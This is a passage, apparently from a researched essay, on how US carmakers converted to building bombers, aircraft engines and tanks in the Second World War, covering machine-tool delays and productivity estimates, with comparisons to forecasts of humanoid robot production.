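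Things looked worse before they improved. Edsel Ford died of cancer in May. On 11 August Army Air Forces officials confronted the company for repeatedly missing schedules, and in September the Air Forces' Materiel Command suggested that the government take over the plant. *Running Of Ford Bomber Plant*, a press report, quotes a letter from that month in which the leaders of the plant's union branch called it "one of the outstanding failures of this war". They complained that Ford could not recruit enough people and was putting up another large building it had no prospect of staffing. They also blamed the company's labour relations, though as union leaders they were not neutral on that subject.

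Within six or seven months of that letter, the plant was building a bomber an hour. Anyone judging it on its first 30 months would have considered it a failure, but its output in 1944 does not show that Ford could have worked at that rate much earlier.

### Building in blocks

Ford coped with design changes partly by grouping them. Under the block system, it built a fixed number of bombers to one design, even if the Army already wanted something different, and then introduced a batch of changes.

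Suppose Ford sets a block at 200 aircraft. While workers build those 200, the Army asks for a better gunsight mounting, thicker armour and a new fuel line. Ford's engineers draw up all three changes, and toolmakers cut the dies and fixtures while the presses keep making the old parts. The plant switches to the new parts at the 201st bomber. If it had made each change as the request came in, it would have disrupted the line three times, and the tools for the second change might not have been ready when the first was finished.

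The drawback is that the plant turns out aircraft already known to be out of date. The bombers in the example would all need the armour fitted after they left the factory. The Army Air Forces sent new aircraft for this kind of work to modification centres, workshops that added or replaced equipment. The first opened in January 1942, and airlines ran many of them because the aircraft makers were too busy. *The Production Record* puts their peak workforce at more than 45,000, more than Willow Run ever employed. Heavy bombers needed the most work, and one aircraft could take many hundreds of hours.

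So a B-24 that the Army had accepted was not necessarily ready for combat, and the output figures leave out much of the work. Most of the B-24Es, the first version built at Willow Run, never saw combat. They were obsolete by the time Ford finished them, and the Army used them for training. The B-24H, which had the nose turret, began leaving the plant in mid-1943. By August 1944, when output was high enough to risk some delay, the Army Air Forces and the B-24's makers had finally agreed to build such changes in at the factory.

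### More bombers from fewer workers

Employment at Willow Run peaked at 42,506 in June 1943. A year later the plant employed 28,411 people, a third fewer, and was building about three times as many bombers.

The official history gives no figure for Ford's labour hours per aircraft. A crude estimate for February 1943, assuming all 37,133 employees worked the standard 54-hour week, is about 115,000 hours for each of that month's 70 aircraft. The same calculation for June 1944, using that year's average monthly output, gives about 20,000 hours.

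The true fall in hours per bomber was smaller, partly because thousands of the people on the payroll in early 1943 were still in training or preparing tools for later production. After April 1943, other factories also took over some of Willow Run's work, and the 1944 estimate leaves out their hours. At Consolidated's San Diego plant, where the official figures include subcontracted work, the hours per B-24 fell about 40 percent, from 24,800 in January 1943 to 14,500 a year later. San Diego had already built more than a thousand B-24s by then, so its workers had less left to learn than Ford's.

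Costs also fell at Ford, where mass production cut the price of a bomber from $379,000 to $216,000, according to Assembly Magazine. Consolidated's cost per aircraft fell from $304,391 in 1942 to $124,516 in 1944 by History of War's figures, so Ford's bombers may have remained more expensive. The two sets of figures may not cover the same costs, though, and Ford had far more tooling to pay for.

By the time Willow Run was working well, the Army needed fewer B-24s. The war was moving towards Japan, and the Army Air Forces wanted the larger B-29, which other companies built. The museum's main history and *Chronology* both say Ford finished its last bomber on 28 June 1945, but The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant* gives May.

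Ford declined its option to buy the plant. A new carmaker, Kaiser-Frazer, moved in and converted it from bombers to cars, building about 739,000 cars there between 1947 and 1953. Kaiser-Frazer could use the floor space, but presumably not the B-24's dies and fixtures.

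## Aircraft engines and the wait for machine tools

Every B-24 needed four engines, so Willow Run's 6,792 complete bombers took more than 27,000, not counting spares. Wright and Pratt & Whitney dominated American aircraft engine production before the war but could not make nearly enough, so from the summer of 1940 the government asked carmakers to build other companies' engines under licence. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, reports that carmakers built well over half of the country's aircraft engines between July 1940 and August 1945. San Jose State University gives a figure of 75 percent, but that matches their share of combat engines in the best month, August 1944, rather than of all engines over the war.

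Engines were the car industry's greatest success in aircraft work, but most of them came from new plants. Even the old plants could not produce them quickly, because they too had to wait for machine tools.

### Why an aircraft engine needed more machining

An aircraft engine has to be much lighter for its power than a car engine. General Motors' Allison V-1710, a fighter engine, weighed 1,300 pounds and produced just over 1,000 horsepower at take-off, according to Army documents collected in *Packard Builds the Rolls-Royce Merlin* (McCutcheon, 2026). The Cadillac V8 in the M5 tank produced 110 horsepower. To save weight, designers leave as little metal in each part as they safely can, so machinists have to cut away material that a car part would keep. They also have to finish the surfaces more smoothly, because a scratch on a thin, heavily loaded part can grow into a crack.

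Geschelin's comparison with the Cadillac car engine covered two other parts besides the connecting rod.

| Part | Allison aircraft engine | Cadillac car engine |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting rod | 93 operations | 25 operations |
| Crankshaft | 80 operations | 62 operations |
| Cylinder block | 17 pieces | 1 piece |

The Allison's crankshaft, the shaft that the pistons turn, needed less than a third more operations than the Cadillac's, but its connecting rod needed almost four times as many. The Allison also had twelve cylinders to the Cadillac's eight, so each engine needed more rods. A cylinder block in 17 pieces adds further work, because machinists must cut matching faces wherever two pieces meet and assemblers must align them.

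Counting operations still understates the number of machines a plant had to buy. At Packard, which built the British Rolls-Royce Merlin, each crankshaft went through 85 operations on 108 machines, according to a caption in Detroit Public Library's *Workers on assembly line for production of Packard Rolls-Royce Merlin XX engines*. Packard probably needed the 23 extra machines because some operations were too slow for one machine to keep up with the line. It planned to build 840 engines a month. With two eight-hour shifts on 25 days a month, it would have needed a finished crankshaft about every 29 minutes, so an operation that took 50 minutes would have needed two machines. A higher target would have required more machines for the same engine.

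### Packard's Merlin

Packard was the third carmaker to consider the Merlin, the engine of the Spitfire fighter. In May 1940 Henry Morgenthau, the Treasury secretary, offered Chrysler the job of building it. Chrysler's staff examined a Merlin at the Army's Wright Field in Ohio, and K. T. Keller replied that designing a new engine would be quicker than producing this one, as McCutcheon records. In June Ford estimated that 3,000 engines would cost $43.5 million, plus $23 million for tooling, but it called these figures guesses and wanted the government to pay the actual cost.

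The proposed terms show why tools were so hard to order early. Ford would build twelve engines for testing and tool up completely in the meantime. If the engines failed, the government would still have to pay Ford for them and for the $23 million of tooling. Colonel Oliver Echols, who was handling the purchase at Wright Field, did not think the War Department had the legal power to sign such a contract.

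The talks collapsed when Henry Ford refused to build engines for the British. That left only the 3,000 American engines, and the tooling would have added about $7,700 to the $14,500 price of each. If the same tools had also built the 6,000 engines that Britain wanted, they would have added about $2,600 to each.

Packard accepted both orders. A Washington report of 3 July 1940, in Papers Past's *Rolls-Royce Engines*, gives the planned rate as 840 engines a month within 15 months. The British government signed its contract on 3 September, according to a photograph caption in the Detroit Public Library's collection. By then Packard had a modest head start. According to McCutcheon, George Mead, an aviation adviser to the government, wrote on 22 August that the company could begin making patterns and dies at once if the Army guaranteed its costs. Packard's engineers were also well into negotiating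 the details, and had agreed to keep British screw threads on the engine itself and use American ones on American accessories.

Accounts differ on whether Packard converted an old factory. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* describes an unused Detroit plant, and adds that neither this contract nor Ford's later one involved converting a car plant then in operation. According to Packard's description on the back of a photograph in Detroit Public Library's *Plan for Packard factory to build Rolls-Royce Merlin XX engines*, the company planned three new factories with 553,171 square feet and took another 500,000 from its existing plants, partly by squeezing departments together. A caption on PackardInfo, a website about the company, says wreckers made room for the main assembly plant by demolishing buildings where Packard had made aircraft engines in the First World War. These may be the unused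 plant in the official history, but they were demolished rather than converted. By floor area, Packard's project was therefore about half new building and half conversion, and the company went on making cars throughout.

The machines were mostly bought for the job. One factory held more than 3,000 of them, costing more than $18 million, according to the Detroit Public Library photograph *Workers operating machinery for production of Packard Rolls-Royce Merlin XX engines*. Another photograph at the library shows that some machines carried a rectangular brass plate marking them as property of the Defense Plant Corporation, and others an oval plate for the British government. Britain had offered to pay for the new plant and provide the machine tools, according to *Packard-Built Merlins* (1943) in the trade magazine Aircraft Production.

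Packard ran its first two Merlins on test stands at a ceremony on 2 August 1941, eleven months after the British contract. The company's publicity describes "a forty-week period" from blueprint to production, but forty weeks before the ceremony was late October 1940, more than seven weeks after the contract and almost four months after the announcement. Like Hudson's 29 days, this count probably leaves out early work. The ceremony date also makes the plant look more ready than it was, because Packard's engineers had been building pilot engines while the production line was still unfinished, according to Detroit Public Library's *Packard engineers checking a Packard Rolls-Royce Merlin XX engine*.

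Packard's fifteen-month deadline fell in October 1941 if counted from the July announcement, or in December if counted from the contract. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Packard V-1650 Merlin* dates full production only to 1942. If that means 840 a month, Packard missed its target by between a few weeks and a year. It later far exceeded the planned rate, building 54,714 Merlins for the Army Air Forces, or roughly 1,200 a month from the beginning of 1942 to the end of the war.

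The Army Air Forces were still short of Merlin engines in 1944, so they authorised a $40 million plant for another company, Continental, knowing that it could not reach full production until some time in 1945. Continental built 797 Merlins before the war ended.

### New plants for Ford and Dodge

Ford agreed in September 1940 to build a different engine, the Pratt & Whitney R-2800, which had 18 cylinders and produced 2,000 horsepower. It built the engines in a new plant next to its River Rouge works in Dearborn, at an initial cost of more than $20 million. In the spring of 1941 the government more than doubled the plant's planned output. By August 1944 Ford was assembling more than 2,400 engines a month, and it built nearly 58,000 by the end of the war, according to The Henry Ford's *Pratt & Whitney Aircraft Engine Components, August 1943*.

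Chrysler's Dodge division started much later and on a larger scale. After Pearl Harbor it took on a plant in Chicago to build Wright engines for the B-29 bomber. The plant and its equipment cost $173 million. It covered 6.43 million square feet, almost as much as the whole American aircraft engine industry had occupied at the start of 1941. It needed over 7,000 machine tools but, according to Wanek, had only three-quarters of them by late 1943, nearly two years after the attack.

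| Programme | Agreement | First engine | Planned rate | Building | Machine tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packard, Merlin | September 1940 | August 1941 | 840 a month; full production in 1942 | About half new, half space in old plants | Mostly bought for the job |
| Ford, Pratt & Whitney R-2800 | September 1940 | Not given | Monthly figure not given; more than doubled in 1941 | New | Mostly new |
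| Dodge Chicago, Wright engine | After Pearl Harbor | Not given | Not given | New | Mostly new; a quarter missing in late 1943 |

The official history gives no first-engine dates or monthly targets for Ford and Dodge, but it does give an average of 23 months for a new engine plant to go from the start of construction to full operation. At that pace, Ford would have reached full production in about August 1942 if it had begun building as soon as it signed, though the larger order may have delayed it. Dodge would have needed until at least November 1943, even if construction had started in the month of Pearl Harbor. A quarter of its tools were missing at about that time, so it can hardly have been at full output.

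Most other carmakers also built engines in new plants. Buick and Studebaker took contracts in the winter of 1940–41, and Chevrolet followed with two new plants. By then officials had concluded that no carmaker would give up part of its factory to engines unless all its competitors did the same, so the government paid for new plants.

This reluctance may have delayed production less than one would expect. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* reports that converting a car engine factory to full production of aircraft engines also took about 23 months. Using an old building saved almost no time because the special machinery took about as long to make as a new plant took to build. According to the same history, conversion was usually quicker than new construction across all kinds of plant, so engines were something of an exception.

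### Why the tools took so long

In 1940 about 200 small firms made most of the machine tools that American industry used. According to Wanek, they employed fewer than 100 people each on average, so fewer than 20,000 in total. Ford's bomber plant alone later employed more than twice that number.

The toolmakers were already busy before the United States began to rearm in earnest. Time reported that exports, normally 20 to 25 percent of output, had risen to perhaps half as European countries equipped their own arms factories. Carmakers, the Army and the Navy were buying too. The toolmakers could have expanded, but many feared that the boom would end and leave them bankrupt, with more factory space than they could use.

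When war orders arrived from almost every industry at once, the wait for machine tools rose to between six and twelve months. Manufacturers made it longer by ordering late. They usually signed their main contracts before ordering tools, and they placed many orders when they already needed the machines. Toolmakers built few machines in advance because they feared that customers would cancel.

Suppose a company signs a contract for engines in January. Its engineers spend two months choosing machines and place the orders in March. Most of the machines arrive in September, but one crankshaft grinder doesn't arrive until the following March. Workers can make other parts in the meantime, but they cannot finish an engine on the production line until the grinder is running. Constructing the factory faster, or starting with an empty car plant, would not get the engines finished any sooner.

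Government officials searched the country for idle machine tools, but many owners kept theirs for future use or ran them on less urgent work. They had good reason to, since a company that gave up a good milling machine in 1941 might have to wait a year for another. But the practice was very wasteful for the country, because a machine could stand idle in one factory while the lack of the same type held up a whole production line in another.

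The government tried to manage the queue with a priority system for machine tools, which Mason Britton, a former publisher of the trade magazine American Machinist, worked out under the National Defense Advisory Commission. According to the magazine's history, he found that officials were convinced the country needed new plants but generally did not realise the buildings would be useless without tools.

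As with metals, priorities could not shorten the wait for machine tools. Keller, whose tank plant had started early, complained that the value of its priorities "melted away like snow on a hot day" as other contractors received theirs. A strict rule could also keep new firms out. *Machine-Tool Shortages*, a Senate committee report in the Congressional Serial Set, found that during the Korean War a small manufacturer needed the right machine tool to bid for a defence contract, but needed a defence contract to get the tool. Large carmakers that already had contracts were less exposed to this problem than the small shops they hoped to use as suppliers.

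### Buying tools before anyone needed them

The obvious remedy was to order the tools before the contracts existed, and only the government could bear the risk. It moved toward this in stages. On 15 August 1940, less than two months after Echols questioned Ford's terms, the assistant secretary of war let aircraft manufacturers buy jigs, dies, machines and materials while they waited for their contracts. These purchases cost more than the new buildings. But each purchase still depended on a particular manufacturer knowing that it would get the work.

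The Defense Plant Corporation went further and set up a pool. It ordered machine tools in bulk before knowing which contractor would use each one, then assigned them as contractors showed a need. In the example above, if the pool had ordered a suitable grinder the previous September, the company could have had it in September instead of the following March. The toolmaker also had a firm customer, so it could expand and build machines without worrying that one contractor's plans would change. If a machine proved surplus, the government bore the loss.

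The corporation placed its first large order, for $235 million of tools, in May 1941, and its orders peaked at $1.361 billion in 1942. Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?* puts the machine tool industry's output at $450 million in 1940 and $775 million in 1941, with $1.5 billion expected in 1942, ten times the output of a normal year. The first order was worth about 30 percent of the industry's 1941 output, and the 1942 orders about 90 percent of the output expected that year. Toolmakers had other customers too, so they could not have delivered all of the corporation's 1942 orders within the year, but the orders gave them good reason to expand.

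The pool was less useful for engines than Wanek suggests in crediting it with making tools immediately available once a contractor needed them. A pool works well for ordinary lathes and mills, which many factories can use, but nobody can stock a machine built for one operation on one engine part before the engine's makers have decided how to produce that part. Dodge was still missing a quarter of its tools in late 1943, even though the country had a surplus of machine tools in 1942, according to the official history, and a substantial one by the middle of 1943. The spare machines were most likely of the wrong kinds. Some would have been standard machines that the pool had ordered in 1941 and 1942, when officials had to guess what contractors would want.

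The surplus of machine tools was probably worth the money, because the lack of one lathe costing a few thousand dollars could hold up a factory that cost tens of millions. Machinery and equipment made up about 61 percent of spending on aircraft plants under the Army Air Forces, and buildings 35 percent.

### Almost no new tools, or 8,128 of them

Two claims about the car industry's tools seem to contradict each other. The summary of Geschelin's paper describes plants converting to war production "with virtually no new machine tools", but Wanek reports that Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools just to make aircraft engines.

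Geschelin's paper appeared in January 1942, while the last civilian cars were still coming off the lines, so it cannot describe a finished conversion. Its summary mentions the lack of new tools while discussing difficulties. A plant that had just lost its car work had to start with the machines it owned, because toolmakers had already promised new ones to others and it could not expect any for many months. The phrase probably describes that situation, and it gives little support to the idea that war production needed few new tools.

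The carmakers had predicted that only 10 to 15 percent of their machine tools could be converted to war work, but by June 1942 about 66 percent of the industry's machine tools were being used for it, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. That figure probably overstates how adaptable the old machines were. It counts a machine as converted if it went from cutting axles for civilian trucks to cutting them for Army trucks, and vehicles and their parts had made up more than half of the industry's munitions in 1941. It may also include machines bought for war work. Even so, the companies' estimate was much too low.

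The figure of 8,128 is harder to interpret. Wanek takes it from Charles Hyde's history of the car industry in the war, but his wording can hardly be right if "machine tool" has its usual meaning, because no company would design thousands of different lathes and grinders for one engine. Ford's engineers might have counted all the machines in the plant, most of which other firms would have designed and built. The size of the number fits this reading. Dodge needed over 7,000 machines for its engine. According to a newspaper report quoted by Assembly Magazine, the same Chicago building held 6,200 in 1951 for a later Pratt & Whitney engine, which had 227 parts and required more than 9,200 operations. At Packard's average of about $6,000 a machine, 8,128 would have cost nearly $49 million. That is far more than the first budget for Ford's plant, but possible after the government more than doubled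 the plant's planned output.

Alternatively, the number may refer to tooling, which Ford's engineers would have had to design. Chrysler's tank plant had about 8,500 special jigs and fixtures for little more than 1,000 machine tools, so a total of 8,128 would be unremarkable for tooling too. This reading fits the word "design" better than it fits "machine tools". Ford almost certainly did not design 8,128 machine tools, and it is unsafe to cite the figure as the number its engines required without knowing what Ford counted.

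The two claims are compatible on either reading because they concern different kinds of work. A car plant in early 1942 could make many weapon parts on the machines it had, with new fixtures and some ingenuity. To produce a complete aircraft engine at a high rate in a new building, Ford had to order thousands of machines or fixtures, starting more than a year before civilian car production stopped. A robot maker could face a similar wait for the machines that make its motors and gears.

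## How long conversion took

American carmakers took between eight months and almost three years to reach their planned production rate, counted from a firm order or the nearest known date. Most completed a first unit within a year. In the table, an old building is one that had made cars or car parts. Cadillac and Fisher Body have no clear order date, so Cadillac's count starts from the Army's approval of its tank and Fisher Body's from its groundbreaking.

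| Case | Count starts | Building | Design already in production elsewhere? | Months to first unit | Months to planned rate | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadillac, M5 light tank | February 1942 | Old | Partly; based on the M3 light tank | 2 | 8–10 | Trial tank in 1941; own engine and gearbox |
| Eastern, Wildcat fighter | February 1942 | Old | Yes | 7 | 22–26 | Little |
| Eastern, Avenger bomber | February 1942 | Old | Just starting | 9 | 22–26 | Little |
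| Packard, Merlin engine | September 1940 | About half new | Yes, in Britain | 11 | 16–27 | A few weeks of engineering talks |
| Chrysler, medium tank | August 1940 | New | No | 11 | 20 | A wooden model |
| Saginaw, machine gun | September 1940 | New | Existing gun, never mass-produced | 6 | Not known | Study in 1939; educational order in 1940 |
| Fisher Body, M4 tank | January 1942 | New | The related M3 medium tank was | 6 | Not known | Plans in 1941; first tanks from an old plant |
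| Ford, B-24 bomber | February 1941 | New | Yes | 19 | 34–35 | Little |
| Dodge, B-29 engine | About January 1942 | New | Not clear | About 24 | Not known | Not known |

Hudson's parts plant and Ford's engine plant are left out for lack of dates. The Dodge figure comes from *Chrysler Shipments of War Products*, which lists the Chicago plant's first 15 engines in January 1944.

### What an old factory saved

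Carmakers that used an old building saved time mainly in reaching the first unit. Eastern flew its first aircraft seven and nine months after the Navy's letters of intent, while Ford needed 19 months at Willow Run. Eastern had no clear advantage after that, taking another 13 to 19 months to reach its planned rate, compared with another 15 or 16 for Ford. Once the first aircraft were finished, both companies had a building and a rough production line but still had to correct drawings, finish tooling, find suppliers and train thousands of people.

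The comparison probably favors Eastern because it ordered its machines in 1942, after toolmakers had been expanding for more than a year. Ford, Packard and Chrysler started in 1940 and 1941, when the backlog of machine tool orders was building up. The official 23-month average for aircraft engine plants, old and new alike, also suggests that using an existing building made little difference to how long the work took.

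The product mattered more, as Chrysler's shipments of very different goods show. Its Mound Road truck plant shipped 12 three-quarter-ton Army trucks in April 1942 and 12,244 in July, while phasing out an older half-ton model. The tank plant took nine months to go from seven tanks a month to 381. Chrysler's Plymouth division took ten months to go from 31 single Bofors anti-aircraft guns a month to 1,600. Dodge took 14 months to go from 15 aircraft engines a month to 1,607, though it was short of machine tools for part of the time before it reached that figure. All these intervals start with the first shipments, so they exclude the earlier tooling. Production of a humanoid robot, which has many small motors and precision gears, would probably grow more like that of the gun or the engine than the truck.

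A design already in production elsewhere helped less than one might expect. Chrysler reached its planned rate in 20 months, although nobody was mass-producing its tank when it signed the contract. Ford took 34 or 35 months with the B-24, which Consolidated was already building. This is not a fair test of the design's effect, because a bomber has far more parts than a tank, but it shows that a working design is not enough to make a complicated product quick to build. Cadillac had a more valuable advantage because it was already making the hardest parts of its tank.

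Most of the cases with a known planned rate took close to two years to reach it. The exceptions were Cadillac's tank, which was faster, and Ford's very large bomber, which was built on a new site and was slower. Two years from the order is therefore a reasonable starting estimate for a complicated product that is new to the company, though a slow project is likely to miss that estimate by more than a fast one beats it.

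### Two percentages for the whole industry

The October 1941 schedule, drawn up while the companies were still selling cars, assigned 62 percent of the industry's defence work to new government-funded plants and 38 percent to converted ones. The actual split varied by product. Chrysler and Fisher Body built three-quarters of the car industry's tanks in their new plants, more than the 62 percent planned for defence work overall.

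Aircraft production is harder to divide between converted and new plants. *Aircraft and Equipment* lists 13,449 aircraft from Eastern's converted plants and 6,792 from Willow Run, not counting Ford's kits. But a B-24 was several times heavier than a carrier aircraft. At the average airframe weight for each type, Willow Run's bombers total about 161 million pounds and Eastern's aircraft 78 to 89 million. The converted plants therefore produced two-thirds of the aircraft, while the new plant produced about two-thirds of the combined weight. The better measure depends on whether one cares about the amount of manufacturing or the number of finished machines.

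In July 1942, 95.1 percent of the car industry was "focused on defense production", according to an estimate that Wanek quotes. In 1940, only 8 percent of its workforce had moved to defence work. Wanek does not define the 1942 measure, which could count workers or the value of goods, but it is most likely a share of the work the industry was doing at the time.

The defence share of a company's output can reach 95 percent without any increase in weapons production. Suppose a company makes $80 million of cars and $20 million of weapons a month, a defence share of 20 percent. If the government then stops car production, the share rises to 100 percent, though the company still makes only $20 million of weapons a month. Most of its former car workers may be at home or moving machines.

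Output in July 1942 was far below later levels. Cadillac built 123 tanks that month, about a quarter of its December total, and neither Eastern nor Willow Run had finished an aircraft. All the country's aircraft makers together delivered 4,097 military planes, which was 45 percent of their best month by number and 27 percent by weight.

According to Wanek, the car industry's production costs had reached $193 million by April 1942. He doesn't say what period this covers, but if it was a monthly figure for defence work, it was less than half the average needed to make $5 billion of war goods that year, the lower end of what the government had requested in January. By mid-1942 the car companies had switched almost completely to war work, but most of the increase in their output was still to come.

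### How fast output grew

National totals show how quickly the whole system expanded, including the companies that had made weapons all along. In the table, the number in brackets is that year's output as a multiple of the previous year's. The tank figures come from Wanek and the aircraft figures from the Army Air Forces' statistics.

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
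| Tanks | 331 | 4,052 (12.2) | 24,997 (6.2) | 29,497 (1.2) | Lower |
| Military aircraft | 6,028 | 19,445 (3.2) | 47,675 (2.5) | 85,433 (1.8) | 95,272 (1.1) |
| Airframe weight, million pounds | 23 | 81 (3.5) | 276 (3.4) | 654 (2.4) | 961 (1.5) |

The twelvefold rise in tank production looks large because the country had built hardly any tanks before. It added about 3,700 tanks to annual output, while the next year's sixfold rise added nearly 21,000. Any comparison with the growth Kokotajlo assumes for robots should allow for the small starting output.

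Weight is a better measure of aircraft output than number, because the aircraft got bigger. Trainers fell from almost half of the aircraft built in 1941 to 8 percent in 1944. The average airframe grew from about 3,800 pounds in 1940 to 10,100 in 1944. Over those four years, output grew 16-fold by number and 42-fold by weight. *The Production Record* gives a 45-fold increase by weight, apparently because it includes spare parts.

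Monthly figures show that growth in airframe output slowed each year from 1941 to 1943. Output in December 1941 was 3.8 times that of December 1940. It increased by a factor of 2.9 over the next year and 2.1 over the year after that. Output therefore doubled about every six months in 1941, every eight months in 1942 and every eleven months in 1943. The number of aircraft built per month peaked at 9,086 in March 1944, and their total weight peaked at just under 90 million pounds in May.

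### When customers stopped asking for more

Tank production stopped growing because the Army wanted fewer tanks. President Roosevelt had asked for 45,000 in 1942, and the plants built a little over half that number, partly because of shortages. By 1943 their capacity was nearly twice their peak output. Wanek's totals work out to an average of roughly 1,550 tanks a month from the start of 1944 to July 1945, down from about 2,460 in 1943.

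Aircraft makers reached the same point later and more gradually. The services had enough trainer aircraft before they had enough of other types, and monthly trainer output fell from 1,995 in December 1942 to 292 two years later. The number of other aircraft produced grew 2.2 times in 1943 and 1.3 times in 1944, so part of the apparent slowdown was a deliberate cut in trainer production.

Supply still limited production of other aircraft for much of 1943. Aluminium was scarce until the summer, and the Army Air Forces and the War Production Board argued over whether shortages or bad management were holding factories back. By the end of the year there was enough aluminium for the government to cancel three new plants for shaping it, and in 1944 the government cut aluminium production for fear of a surplus. Employment at aircraft companies had also started to fall by the end of 1943, though output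 kept rising until the spring of 1944.

The change from older heavy bombers to the B-29 explains some of the later decline, since a factory loses output when it switches models. Monthly deliveries of the older types fell from 1,509 in March 1944 to 852 in December, while B-29 deliveries rose from 60 to 190. But the combined weight of monthly deliveries fell by about a quarter. Lower demand better explains most of that fall, because the Army was reducing its orders for older bombers and plants such as Willow Run had already shown they could build more.

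The peak therefore gives only a minimum for what the factories could have produced. *Industrial Mobilization*, a history of the American war economy, likewise argues that output in late 1943 could have been higher if the government had not taken from August 1939 to May 1943 to settle how to run the effort. Robot makers might also run out of customers, but if robots were cheap and useful enough, the makers would be more likely to run out of parts first.

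### Did the change make factories less productive?

A country can make more weapons by using more workers and machines or by using the same ones better. Two economists have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about how much American factories improved during the war.

Field (2025) argues in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that manufacturing became less productive. He measured total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, in 1941 and 1948 because both years were close to peacetime conditions and had more meaningful prices than the years in between.

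For output, Field took the value that manufacturers added to their materials and corrected it for inflation using consumer prices. For labour he combined the number of full-time workers with their weekly hours. For capital he added government-owned plants to private ones, which increased the total by 8 percent in 1941 and by 32 percent in 1948. He then applied a standard formula:

productivity growth = output growth − (0.7 × labour growth) − (0.3 × capital growth)

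By his estimate, capital grew 6.75 percent a year, which should have added about two percentage points a year to output. Output grew much less than labour and capital together would imply, so productivity fell by 1.4 percent a year and was roughly 9 percent lower in 1948 than in 1941. Between 1929 and 1941 it had risen by about 3 percent a year.

Manufacturing productivity fell faster during the war, by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944, according to Field (2023) in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*. He is less sure of the year-to-year wartime estimates, because munitions made up roughly 40 percent of manufacturing in 1944 and had no ordinary market price.

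His main explanation is that factories suddenly had to make unfamiliar products and then, a few years later, stop making them. Shortages also led companies to hoard materials and made production lines run intermittently. He accepts that workers learned quickly, but most of what they learned applied to one product.

Field's example is a factory that switches from building B-24s to building B-29s. The cost of a B-24 falls as workers gain experience. The first B-29s cost far more, and then their cost falls too. Costs fall in almost every month, yet the factory may be no more productive at the end than at the beginning. Whether it is depends on how many B-24s one B-29 was worth. A B-29 cost about three times as much, so if it was also three times as useful, bomber prices did not really rise. Market prices can't settle how useful it was, because bombers had no private buyers.

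The economist Robert Gordon and others still doubt Field's conclusion. The comparison with 1948 avoids the worst of the price problem, but it is only indirect evidence about conversion. It covers all manufacturing, including factories that never changed product, and counts government plants that were used much less after the war. Those idle plants were a cost of the war effort, but they are weak evidence that a converted car plant was working badly in 1944.

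In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) studied individual aircraft plants using monthly reports that manufacturers had to send to the Army Air Forces. The reports covered 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, in 204 combinations of plant and model. He started with the hours that production workers spent on the last plane delivered each month, including hours at suppliers that made its sections, and then adjusted for how intensively each plant used its equipment.

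Officials tended to give orders to plants they expected to do well, so a simple comparison might make it look as if big orders raised productivity when expected productivity had led to the big orders. To address this problem, Ilzetzki used the output of the same broad type of aircraft at all the other plants. If the military decided it needed more bombers, for example, orders would rise at most bomber plants for reasons that had little to do with any one plant. This method could still mislead if something else, such as a new supply of aluminium, helped all the bomber plants at the same time.

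An earlier version of *Learning by Necessity* (2024) found that a 1 percent increase in demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent in the average plant. Plants running close to their limits at the start of the war improved by 60 to 100 percent more than others in the following year. These plants sent more work to suppliers and controlled absenteeism better, and there is weaker evidence that they adopted production lines sooner. The published version reaches the same main conclusions.

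The Army Air Forces' own figures also show that the labour needed to build an airframe, including subcontracted work, fell by between 28 and 59 percent from January 1943 to January 1944 for the seven aircraft for which *The Production Record* gives hours.

Field and Ilzetzki can both be right. For example, a car factory with a productivity of 100 might start at 30 when it converts to aircraft and reach 60 within a year. Ilzetzki would see productivity double, because his data begin with the aircraft, while Field would see it drop from 100 to 60. If the factory went back to cars in 1945, it would also lose most of what it had learned about aircraft.

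Field's work suggests that skill at making cars may be of little use at first in a robot plant, while Ilzetzki's suggests that the plant would improve fast once the line is busy. Unlike the wartime plants, a robot maker could go on making its product for many years, so it would benefit for longer from what its workers learned.

### Three dates to count from

How long conversion took for the country as a whole depends on the starting date. The table gives months from the start of serious rearmament in May 1940, from the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and from the end of civilian car production in February 1942. Field dates the overall peak of economic mobilization to November 1943.

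| Milestone | From May 1940 | From Pearl Harbor | From the stop order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car industry about 95 percent on war work, July 1942 | 26 | 7 | 5 |
| Aircraft output by weight passes half its peak, April 1943 | 35 | 16 | 14 |
| Peak of economic mobilization, November 1943 | 42 | 23 | 21 |
| Peak number of aircraft, March 1944 | 46 | 27 | 25 |
| Peak aircraft weight, May 1944 | 48 | 29 | 27 |

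The United States took about three years from May 1940 to reach half of its peak aircraft output and four years to reach the peak. May 1940 is the fairest starting point for the whole economy because the count then includes the time needed to build plants and expand the supply of machine tools. It also includes many months when carmakers could still put civilian sales first, so a government or company in a greater hurry could presumably have saved some time, though the records cannot show how much.

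Measuring conversion time from Pearl Harbor, in December 1941, leaves out the preparation already under way. Chrysler's tank plant was running by then, Ford was making bomber parts at Willow Run, and toolmakers were working through large government orders. This head start was much bigger than spending and output figures suggest. By Field's calculation, the government had done only about 5 percent of its 1940–45 defence spending, in real terms, and companies had completed only one in twelve of the period's aircraft, or closer to one in 24 by weight.

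Counting from the order to stop car production gives the shortest and most misleading conversion times. Within five months of the order, the car industry was working almost entirely on war goods, which is probably where the idea of a very fast conversion comes from. But aircraft output took 14 months to pass half its peak and more than two years to reach the peak.

Eastern is the best check on how long conversion took when measured from the stop order, because its plants received their first aircraft orders only days after civilian car production ended. The plants were empty and had experienced managers, a customer that would take every plane and a company willing to teach them the design. They could also buy machines from an industry that had been expanding since 1940. Even so, they needed about two years to reach their planned rate. A robot maker that had to wait for its motor and gear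 suppliers to expand would be closer to the position of manufacturers in May 1940, before the machine industry had expanded.

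## Recent conversions: ventilators in 2020 and Tesla's robot line

General Motors and Ford each began making ventilators about a month after agreeing to in the spring of 2020. Those programmes are finished, but neither company converted a car line for them. In 2026 Tesla stopped making two of its cars and started building humanoid robots in the same part of the factory. This is much closer to what robot forecasters have in mind, but the robot line is still far from its planned production rate.

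### Ventilators from car-parts plants

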